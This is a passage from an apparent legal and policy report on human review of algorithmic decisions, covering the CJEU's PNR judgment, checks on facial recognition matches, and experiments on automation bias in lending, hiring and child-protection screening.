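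The two kinds of hit need different checks. If a passenger has the same name as a wanted man, the reviewer can compare their dates of birth or passport numbers. The booking may contain neither, and nobody has verified its contents, so she depends on passport data that the airline may have collected. With that data, she can often tell whether the passenger is the wanted man.

If the passenger did pay cash for a late ticket, the match is correct, but the reviewer still has to decide whether that is grounds for suspicion. The booking record is of little help here. Its change history might show that he had to rebook after a cancellation, but not that he was travelling to a funeral at short notice.

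### Five false hits in six

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that implements the directive. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in case C-817/19, usually called *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU described the directive as introducing continuous, untargeted and systematic surveillance of everyone who travels by air. The Court still found it valid, provided that member states interpret it narrowly. For example, the directive lets units use any "relevant" database, but the Court limited them to databases of people or objects sought or under alert.

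According to paragraph 106 of the judgment, individual review showed that at least five out of six people identified in 2018 and 2019 were false hits. The Court took this figure from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which accompanied a review of the directive. In a letter about the same review, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) cites similar statistics for 2019, when the software flagged 0.59% of passengers and the units passed on 0.11%. Per million passengers, that is 5,900 hits, of which reviewers dismissed about 4,800.

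These figures measure how often reviewers rejected the software's results, not how often the software was wrong. Some dismissed passengers might have been smugglers, and some of the one in six whose data went to the police might have been innocent. The high override rate shows that reviewers weren't approving every hit, but it doesn't prove that they chose well. To check that, the units would have to follow up the passengers they referred to the police and a sample of those they dismissed.

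The Court accepted that so many false hits, along with the offenders the software missed, could make the system less suitable for fighting crime. It did not consider the system unsuitable, because the software had already identified some dangerous passengers. It added in paragraph 124 that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification". EU law can therefore allow a very inaccurate filter if people remove its errors before anyone suffers serious consequences. The Court did not examine how well the reviewers were removing errors.

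Thönnes, who had previously worked for an organisation that was litigating against the directive, argues in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022) that the Court should have struck it down. Terrorists and serious criminals are so rare among air passengers that a high share of false hits is almost inevitable, and he finds it hard to imagine review criteria that could make up for this. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula add that the Court never said how many false hits would be too many.

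Their criticism is more convincing for matches against criteria than for matches against databases. However rare wanted men are, a reviewer can use passport numbers to clear hundreds of passengers who share a wanted man's name, but she has no comparable way to clear hundreds who were flagged for paying cash.

### The Court's rules for the review

Paragraphs 203 to 213 of the judgment set out how the review must work. The unit must not pass on a hit unless the review finds something that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. It must also withhold a hit if it has reason to believe the processing led to discrimination. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the unit must establish "objective review criteria". These rules and criteria should let reviewers check whether a passenger may really be involved in such a crime and whether the automated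 processing discriminates.

The second check requires comparing many passengers' files. The unit has all the records, but the directive forbids it from processing data that reveal ethnic origin or religion and requires it to delete any such data it receives. It may know passengers' nationality from their passport data, but nationality is only a rough substitute for either.

The unit must also document its processing, including the individual reviews, so that others can check whether it was lawful. When deciding what to do about a passenger, the police must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's result.

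The Court held that a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work so that she can decide whether to sue, but at that stage the authorities don't necessarily have to tell her the criteria themselves. If she sues, the court hearing her case must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the software applied them. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake. The unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority can inspect the criteria and databases without waiting for a complaint.

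A passenger can use these rights only if she knows about the hit. Thönnes and Vavoula think the judgment implies a duty to notify people once a reviewer has confirmed a hit, but neither the directive nor most national laws expressly impose one. Border police may take a passenger aside for questioning because she paid in cash, and she may never learn that this was the reason.

The judgment also leaves member states to work out the objective criteria, and Thönnes found none in the text. A useful criterion for the cash-payment rule might require the reviewer to find at least one further fact that points to trafficking and to search the booking for innocent explanations. The Court already requires something similar of the automated criteria, which must take account of "exonerating" as well as "incriminating" circumstances.

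### Does the judgment ban machine learning?

In paragraph 194, the Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out "artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems ('machine learning')". It described such systems as able to change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

Paragraph 195 gives the opacity of such technology as a further reason. If nobody can tell why a program produced a hit, the individual review may become redundant. The passenger may also lose her right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because she could not show that the result was discriminatory. The Court was following its Advocate General, who advises it before it rules. According to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, he had said that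 human review is effective only if it is possible to understand why the algorithm produced a match.

Commentators disagree about how much this prohibits. Thönnes defends a narrow reading, in which the Court excluded systems that can change their criteria without human review, systems too opaque for an effective remedy, or both. On the broad reading, the Court excluded all machine learning. Kuşkonmaz (2026) comes close to this view in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*. She understands the Court to distinguish human-coded rules from self-learning algorithms, which are not permissible because they are opaque. Gerards finds the passage ambiguous and thinks it probably allows machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions.

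The two readings differ mainly over models that developers train on past data and then fix before anyone uses them.

| How the unit gets its criteria | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Officers write them from experience | Allowed | Allowed |
| A trained model that staff approve and fix, and whose hits they can explain | Allowed | Prohibited |
| A trained model that staff approve and fix, but whose hits nobody can explain | Probably prohibited, because of paragraph 195 | Prohibited |
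| A model that changes its own criteria without human review | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The wording of paragraph 194 supports the narrow reading, that the Court did not ban all machine learning. A fixed model's criteria exist before the screening starts, so they are pre-determined in the ordinary sense. The phrase "without human intervention or review" would also add little if the Court had meant to ban all machine learning. However, the Court put "machine learning" in brackets as if it were another name for self-learning systems, and paragraph 195 refers to the opacity of artificial intelligence in general.

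The narrow reading would still restrict the units considerably. Thönnes accepted in 2022 that the two conditions might cover most of the AI software then available, but warned that security agencies could get around them with a system that involves some human intervention or gives satisfactory reasons for its results. A unit that wanted to use a fixed model would therefore have to convince a court not only that someone approved the model, but also that its reviewers can find out why the model selected a particular passenger.

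### Replacing one bias with another

People have to develop the criteria if software may not. Paragraph 199 lets the authorities consider how passengers behave when preparing for and making a journey, and rely on their own experience of what that behaviour suggests. Gerards objects that people also think in stereotypes, so relying on their judgement may replace one risk of discrimination with another. She also doubts that human profiling would be more transparent or produce fewer errors.

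The same problem can arise when officials review hits. Thönnes and Vavoula warn that reviewers may follow the software selectively, as respondents to the Dutch consultation also feared. A reviewer might quickly dismiss a hit on a businessman but pass on an identical hit on a young man from a minority group. The police who receive the second file may share the reviewer's prejudice and so fail to correct it. This bias could be hard to detect, particularly if the units have thousands of false hits to review.

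Gerards thinks the Court's procedural safeguards protect people better than human intervention does. The main argument for these safeguards is that they don't rely on the reviewer to notice her own bias. If the unit records each review and the reasons for it, an inspector can compare two files and ask why the reviewer treated them differently. Courts and supervisory authorities can also examine the criteria, which a reviewer working through a list of hits is unlikely to question. Gerards would have liked the Court also to require developers to protect against discrimination when training algorithms, and to include mechanisms that detect discriminatory results.

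These safeguards are useful only if someone examines the records. A supervisory authority with too few staff might never examine the criteria, even with full access to them. The Court seems to have anticipated this, since it required member states to give the authority, the data protection officer and the unit enough staff and equipment for their reviews.

### What has changed since 2022

The EDPB first commented on the judgment in December 2022 and gave more detailed advice in March 2025. Its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) says that some member states had begun to adapt, but there was still a "substantial lack of implementation efforts". It does not say which states had done what. When the EDPB reissued the statement in July 2026, it changed only a footnote.

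The EDPB wants units to apply the test of reasonable suspicion before the software screens anyone, rather than waiting until they review hits. The facts on which a unit bases its targeting should already be able to support such a suspicion. Applied strictly, this would rule out many targeting criteria, because a late booking and a cash payment hardly justify suspecting someone. It would also leave reviewers with fewer false hits. The EDPB recommends clear rules on what the authorities must tell passengers, but it doesn't supply the missing review criteria or take a position on machine learning.

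The Court ruled that states may screen all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. Regulation (EU) 2025/13, which covers passengers' passport data, now contains criteria for selecting flights within the EU. The EDPB considers these criteria consistent with the judgment.

Governments have found it harder to agree. Kuşkonmaz reports that Austria rejected a proposal to use Europol's terrorism reports to decide when the threat is serious enough, while Belgium wanted new legislation. Governments are also reluctant to share their risk assessments with each other, which makes common criteria less likely.

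### What carries over to Article 11

*Ligue des droits humains* interprets the PNR Directive in the light of the Charter. It does not interpret Article 11 of the LED, although the LED also governs the units' processing of personal data. A court deciding a case under Article 11 could use the judgment only by analogy.

The analogy is strongest for paragraph 195, because the right to an effective remedy comes from the Charter and doesn't depend on the word "pre-determined". If a police force in an EU country used an opaque model to forecast whether suspects would reoffend, a suspect could argue, as the Court did about air passengers, that he can't challenge a forecast nobody can explain. He could also cite the Court's statement that the police must be prepared to prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. The analogy is strengthened by the PNR Directive's ban on decisions taken "only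 by reason of" automated processing, which is very close to the wording of Article 11.

Paragraph 194 is harder to transfer. Article 11 does not require pre-determined criteria, so it contains no equivalent ban on self-learning systems. It also does not require a person to review every hit, because national law can authorise solely automated decisions if it provides safeguards. The Court also set its strict rules in response to the screening of millions of people who were not suspected of anything. A government could argue that a tool which assesses only people already in custody interferes less with fundamental rights and needs fewer safeguards. It could not make that argument about other mass screening systems, such as the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa, to which Thönnes and Vavoula want to apply the Court's standards.

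## Human review of facial recognition matches

A reviewer can check a facial recognition match by judging whether the two photographs show the same person, without knowing how the software reached its result. An official reviewing an airline passenger who paid cash for a late ticket has no comparable evidence to look at. Facial matching is therefore the most favourable case for a reviewer who can't interpret the model. Even so, ordinary officers make many mistakes when comparing faces, although a small number of specialists do much better.

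### Why a search finds look-alikes

Facial recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers and calculates how similar two sets are. A passport gate compares the traveller's face only with her passport photo. A search compares one picture with every face in a database and returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, called a candidate list. Someone then has to decide whether any of the candidates is the right person. Live facial recognition compares people walking past a camera with a police watchlist and alerts officers when a similarity score reaches a preset threshold.

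A similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. The software used in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) classed any pair with a similarity of at least 60% as a match, so a score of 70% meant only that the pair was above this threshold. In the Vienna case, the police could not tell from the score of 91.15% alone how likely it was that they had found the right man.

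A search can return a full list of candidates even if the person in the picture is not in the database. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like a suspect to fool a careful observer. A database of 1,000 faces probably contains no such person, but a database of a million contains about ten, and the software tends to put them at the top of the list. The reviewer's comparisons therefore become harder as the database grows.

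White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, found signs of this effect. In an earlier experiment, people who looked for a face in a ten-person line-up were wrong 30% of the time. When software picked the candidates from more than a million passport photos, untrained people were wrong more than half the time, partly because the photos of the same person were taken years apart. But ageing can't explain the errors people made when the applicant wasn't on the list. White and colleagues suggest that the strangers the software found were easier to mistake for the applicant.

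### Passport officers, examiners and super-recognisers

White and colleagues tested staff of the Australian Passport Office, which searches its database for people who apply for a second passport under another name. Each participant worked through 180 lists, each showing an applicant and eight candidates. Half the lists contained an earlier photo of the applicant, and the participant had 18 seconds per list to pick it out or answer that it wasn't there.

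The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists as part of their job did no better than 48 untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their working day comparing faces in detail, did far better than both groups. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* later reported results on the same kind of list for seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. It also reported results from a test in which people compared two pictures at a time.

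| Group | Correct on candidate lists | Correct on pairs of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 46–48% | 82% |
| Passport review officers | 48% | – |
| Forensic examiners | 69% | 90% |
| Super-recognisers | 76% | 97% |

The review officers got about half their decisions wrong, scoring slightly below the 50% that someone would have achieved by answering "not there" for every list. They still did much better than random choice among the nine possible answers, which would be right only 11% of the time. Years of service made no difference to accuracy, but individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so an employer would learn more about its reviewers' accuracy by testing them than by looking at their experience.

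The examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. They overlooked the right person about as often as everyone else. In a police search, picking the wrong person puts an innocent person under suspicion, so the examiners were better at avoiding the error that matters most to the people on the list. The study doesn't establish whether this advantage came from training, feedback from colleagues or talent that had drawn them to the job.

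A police force should not take 48% as an estimate of its own officers' accuracy. Two thirds of the applicants in the test were children, adolescents or very young adults, whose faces change quickly. Real lists also contain the applicant's photo far less often, because by one estimate only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. When matches are that rare, reviewers may overlook more of them. The finding that ordinary officers did no better than untrained people is more reliable and agrees with other research. White et al. (2014) had passport officers compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos and also did no better than students.

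The evidence for super-recognisers has become stronger. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, report on a project open to all of Berlin's roughly 18,000 police officers. Of the 270 who completed every test, 68 qualified as super-recognisers on standard laboratory tests. These 68 also did better than their colleagues on all five parts of a test made from real police images. The wrong answers in that test were faces that an algorithm had mistaken for the target, so the results suggest that some officers can catch software's errors.

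The laboratory tests also missed some officers who did very well with the police images, and the super-recognisers had different strengths and weaknesses. Ramon helped to develop the police test. The 270 participants were volunteers and probably better than average. Unlike an officer reviewing a match, they did not see the software's answer.

Examiners and super-recognisers also express doubt differently. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners used all of a seven-point scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognisers mostly gave confident answers. For an officer deciding whether to make an arrest, an examiner who reports that two faces are probably the same may be more useful than a super-recogniser who is nearly always sure.

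### How accurate the software has become

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared people and four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 on the same difficult test. Examiners, facial reviewers and super-recognisers all did better than students and fingerprint examiners. The newest algorithm scored above the median examiner.

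Algorithms have improved since. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*, published in November 2025, describes the algorithms as at least as good as the best people. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) ran 78 pairs of faces through a research system. It classified every pair correctly, so they had to invent errors to study how people handle the software's mistakes.

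These results come mostly from reasonably clear photographs. Kokje and colleagues note that even the best systems perform poorly on low-quality or badly lit images, which are common in security camera video. A reviewer who knows little about faces can still see when a picture is too blurred to support any conclusion.

### When the reviewer already knows the software's answer

The software shows officers only the faces it rates as similar, so a reviewer begins each check knowing that it has found a possible match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect of such knowledge using the answers of 343 volunteers who had judged twelve difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw no earlier answer. The others saw each pair with a label, "same" or "different", presented as the earlier judgement of a computer or a person. Each pair was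 labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the rest, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

| What the volunteer saw | Strangers judged to be the same person | Real matches recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different" | 17% | 66% |

In such a judgment, a person may be unable to see the difference between two faces, or may require too little resemblance before answering "same". Howard and colleagues separated these two problems and found that the labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required but had no measurable effect on how well they could tell faces apart. A reviewer who sees an alert may therefore study the faces as carefully as she would without it and still accept a weaker likeness.

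An algorithm's answer seems to influence people more when faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) that this influence was greater when masks covered part of the faces.

Recent experiments with more realistic software have produced similar results. Hua and colleagues showed 129 members of the public each pair of faces for two to ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, then saw a simulated system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. They were right on 65.3% of the pairs on their own and 78.9% with the system's help. The system would have done better without them, because they rejected many of its correct answers. They also accepted some of its wrong ones. When the system was wrong, participants who had been guessing switched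 to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had felt certain.

The faces had disappeared by the time these participants saw the system's answer, so they couldn't look again. Kokje and colleagues left the faces on the screen and still found that wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. Displaying the similarity score didn't help them catch the software's errors. Whether they believed the software was 95% or 70% accurate made no significant difference.

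The participants in both studies were mostly or entirely amateurs, and individual performance varied widely around the averages. In one of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 33 of 75 people did better than the software when they could see its similarity scores. Some people can evidently improve on accurate software, but an organisation has to identify them.

Combining human and software judgments works better when they are made independently. Hua and colleagues cite research in which a statistical combination of independent judgments was more accurate than either the person or the algorithm alone. Phillips and colleagues also found that averaging several examiners' ratings improved accuracy. A controller could apply this to a search of stored photographs by having an examiner rate each candidate before seeing the software's scores or ranking. The examiner would still know that the software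 had selected these faces, but not which one it ranked highest.

A further difficulty, raised by Howard and colleagues, is that the same facial features may mislead both people and algorithms. Both can mistake one stranger for another who has the same nose and jaw. The benefits caseworker who checked a flag against the register that had produced it faced a similar problem, because she had no independent evidence. For a facial match, that evidence has to come from outside the two pictures, such as a tattoo on the suspect that the man in the video lacks, or proof that the suspect was at work when the crime took place.

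### A man stopped near London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, police officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge station. A live facial recognition camera had matched him with his brother, who was on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist. According to the High Court judgment in the case he later brought, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the officers doubted that he was the man on the list. They questioned him anyway, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

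A close relative is about the hardest comparison a reviewer can face, but these officers noticed that something was wrong. The check failed because they continued the stop despite their doubt. Thompson also had evidence that didn't depend on his face. He says in Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* that he cooperated but that his bank cards and passport weren't enough to convince the police. The police later paid him a settlement.

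Officers in such a situation need a rule for when to let someone go. If they can stop a person because of an alert but must be nearly certain before releasing him, the software's result outweighs their own assessment. In the PNR judgment, the court instead gave priority to the reviewer's conclusion.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the police's policy on live facial recognition, and the High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. The judgment's description of the technology includes a human review, in which officers examine the two images after an alert and decide what to do, if anything. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) adds that a trained operator watches the live video.

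The claimants argued that the policy left officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for, in breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found the policy's limits on locations, watchlists and authorisation clear enough. Nobody asked it to rule on whether the cameras were a proportionate measure, and it said it was not concerned with their merits. It also did not have to decide whether officers' checks work, so the judgment supports the police's rules for using the cameras but is not evidence that officers reliably reject wrong matches. Thompson said he would seek to appeal.

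The police's own figures also provide little evidence of how well officers handle false alerts. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year and produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. (Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over* puts the number of faces at 4.2 million.) Twelve false alerts would be very few, but that is also too small a sample to judge officers by. Counting arrests also leaves out people whom officers stop, question and release, so it would have missed Thompson's stop.

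London police are moving some of the checking away from the street. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a pilot in Croydon in which staff monitored lamppost cameras remotely while officers on the ground identified the people matched. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests. The officer on the ground can add a lot to the check because she can talk to the person and look at documents, but she approaches him after both the software and a colleague have treated him as a possible match.

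### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers facial recognition used for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing them with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule is due to apply from December 2027.

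How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. For a rough estimate, suppose that reviewers perform like Howard and colleagues' volunteers who saw the label "same", and that they check 1,000 wrong matches and 1,000 right ones.

| Who must confirm | Wrong matches confirmed | Right matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 250 | 720 |
| Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated | 63 | 518 |
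| Two reviewers who make identical mistakes | 250 | 720 |

If the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, she removes three quarters of the remaining errors but also loses about 200 correct identifications. She changes nothing if they both make the same mistakes. Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between, because some strangers look so alike that almost anyone would confuse them.

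If the second reviewer knows that the first confirmed the match, the two are more likely to make the same mistakes. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, an answer that supposedly came from a person influenced volunteers as much as one from a computer, although more of them said they distrusted people than computers. No volunteer saw answers from both, so the experiment can't show how much a colleague's confirmation adds to the software's influence. A junior officer may also agree with a senior one for reasons unrelated to the faces.

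The word "separately" suggests that each person must reach her own conclusion, but the Act does not expressly bar the second reviewer from knowing the first one's answer. Hiding that answer would be easy in most software. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that organisations may satisfy a checklist without making their oversight effective. This rule is open to that problem because an inspector can count two signatures but can't tell from them whether the second person looked at the faces.

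The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force can't exempt itself, because the exception depends on a law. But a country could pass such a law, and its police could then act on one officer's confirmation, while a private company using similar software would still need confirmation from two people.

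The best argument for the exception is that a wanted man may walk past a camera and disappear into a station before a second person has looked at the match. This argument doesn't apply to searches of stored photographs. In the Vienna case, weeks passed between the search and the questioning, so a second officer would have had time to compare the pictures. A legislator could limit the exception to live cameras and keep the two-person rule for everything else. Even with live cameras, officers could stop someone after one check and wait for a second before arresting him.

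## Experiments on people who review algorithmic scores

A credit score predicts what an applicant will do, so a loan officer who reviews it has to decide how far to rely on it long before anyone knows whether it was right. In experiments and in real agencies, some reviewers rely on such scores too much, others ignore useful ones, and a few correct errors well.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A child protection worker makes an error of commission if she investigates a harmless family because its score is high, and an error of omission if she overlooks a dangerous home because the software didn't flag it.

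Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard output that would have helped. Early experiments found it in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes, even when the algorithm was more accurate than the human alternative. Selective adherence means following the output when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. It resembles the selective automation bias that respondents to the Dutch consultation described.

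### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct software that discriminates. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and were paid according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

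About a third of the professionals decided without software. Another third saw grades from a "generic" system, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told the professionals which system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

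Even when either system favored one applicant as strongly as possible, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so the warning doesn't seem to have made them more careful. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about relying on warnings, although their doubts concerned automation bias, not discrimination.

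The advice still influenced whom the professionals chose. Without software, they slightly favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic one reversed it, most clearly among male professionals. The generic system also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. Human oversight therefore failed to stop the software's discrimination. German professionals remained biased against Italian applicants even when they used the fair system.

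The evidence for selective adherence was mixed. The software that favoured men influenced men more than women, as one would expect if people follow advice that suits them. But its bias against Italians had a larger effect on the Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias on their own. (Elsewhere, the report describes the Germans as the more influenced group.)

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Their evidence is that the professionals overrode the fair system to favour applicants who suited their own preferences, and followed the generic system more often when its advice matched those preferences. On average, the applicants the professionals chose also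 did worse than those the software recommended. For bankers, the table gives the average repayment on a loan of 100 units, and for human resources staff, the average number of sums solved.

| Professionals and system | Chosen without software | Chosen with software | Software's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers, generic | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Bankers, fair | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Human resources, generic | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
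| Human resources, fair | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Most professionals would have earned more by following either system. On their own, they did about as well as if they had chosen at random, and the software did not improve their choices. The software's advantage may be smaller than the table shows, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate group of applicants.

The professionals also saw only the same six facts as the generic system, so when they overrode it, they were reading the same data differently. Interviewed afterwards, 13 of them said they thought their contribution at work was to judge each case individually and assess "soft" qualities, such as how someone comes across in a job interview. The experiment reduced that interview to a grade, so it is a good test of a reviewer who sees only what is on a screen, but not of a recruiter who has met the applicant.

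The interviewed professionals tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. In the experiment, people who said they had relied on the software did not follow it any more often than the others, so an organisation can't find out whether its staff defer to a system just by asking them.

### When people follow wrong advice

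De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a possible reason why some studies find that people rely too much on software and others find that they rely on it too little. Research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis, such as a pilot identifying a fault or a doctor identifying a disease, where someone could in principle find the correct answer. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied forecasts of what people will do. These forecasts are often wrong no matter who makes them, so users soon see the software fail.

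Several results fit this explanation. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists examined 50 mammograms with suggestions from software. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate. The volunteers who saw a system's answer while comparing faces also had a question with a correct answer, and they too accepted some of the system's mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had to forecast behaviour, and they mostly relied on their own judgement.

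Reliance on software depends on more than the type of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance, while having to answer for one's decisions reduced it. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute automation bias to interacting technical, psychological and social causes. An agency that cuts the time for each review may therefore create the bias in staff who did not have it before.

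Civil servants have not always deferred to algorithms either. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments, summarised in VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm did not follow it more than those who believed it came from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines in that task, but participants may still have tended to accept advice from anyone who sounded authoritative.

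In the second experiment, with 904 people, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. This result may not hold for professionals in general, because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert. If they are right, the effect could fade as people forget about the scandal.

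*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored automated recommendations were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. Such a monitor could make many corrections and still miss the worst errors.

### Are people and software better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. This loss is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it occurred mainly in decision-making tasks.

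The meta-analysis also found that people and software working together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate, but worse than the software alone when the software was more accurate. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is an example of the second situation, since the software's choices were better than the professionals'.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a bail trial in Dane County as the first field experiment of its kind. Seeing the risk tool's output had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues later compared the judge with the tool on its own and found that following the tool automatically would generally have produced worse decisions, so a judge who ignored it was not necessarily showing algorithm aversion.

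In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues from the experimental record that people can't make the corrections these policies rely on, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look legitimate. Most of the laboratory evidence supports this view. But laboratory participants usually have only the information given to the software, while the best field evidence comes from an office where the reviewers had much more.

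### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people phone a hotline to report that a child may be suffering neglect or abuse. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016 the worker has seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records on everyone involved, including earlier welfare cases, criminal history and the use of health services. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

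Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been corrupting some of the data used to calculate the scores. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The fault created conditions that nobody could ethically have set up as an experiment with real children. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate what each score should have been and compare it with the score the worker saw.

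They analysed 11,802 reports in which the worker had a free choice.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that appeared only because of the fault | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11–15 | about 30% |

The workers evidently did not just follow the displayed scores. They closed a third of the cases labelled "mandatory", even though this required prior approval, and they closed wrongly labelled ones more often than correctly labelled ones. They were best at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases that should have been labelled mandatory, they investigated roughly the same share however low the displayed score was.

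The social workers' findings support the call workers' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others. This is not a fully independent check, since a social worker may have reacted to the same facts as the call worker.

The workers were less successful at protecting families from scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable pattern for overestimated risk outside the highest range of scores, and even within that range the correction was modest. If one in five "mandatory" labels was due to the fault, the workers would have investigated about 68% of the correctly labelled families and 57% of the wrongly labelled ones. Such a review multiplies the odds that a label is right by only 1.2, compared with nine for the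 reviewer who had independent evidence in the benefit-fraud example.

Judges in Maryland showed the opposite tendency, according to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. When people had miscalculated the recommended sentences, judges tended to discount those that were too high but followed some that were too low. A call worker may fear leaving a child in danger more than ordering an unnecessary visit, while a judge may fear imposing an excessive sentence. If so, reviewers are best at catching the errors they already worry about, and whether that helps the person affected depends on the reviewer's job.

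### What the call workers knew

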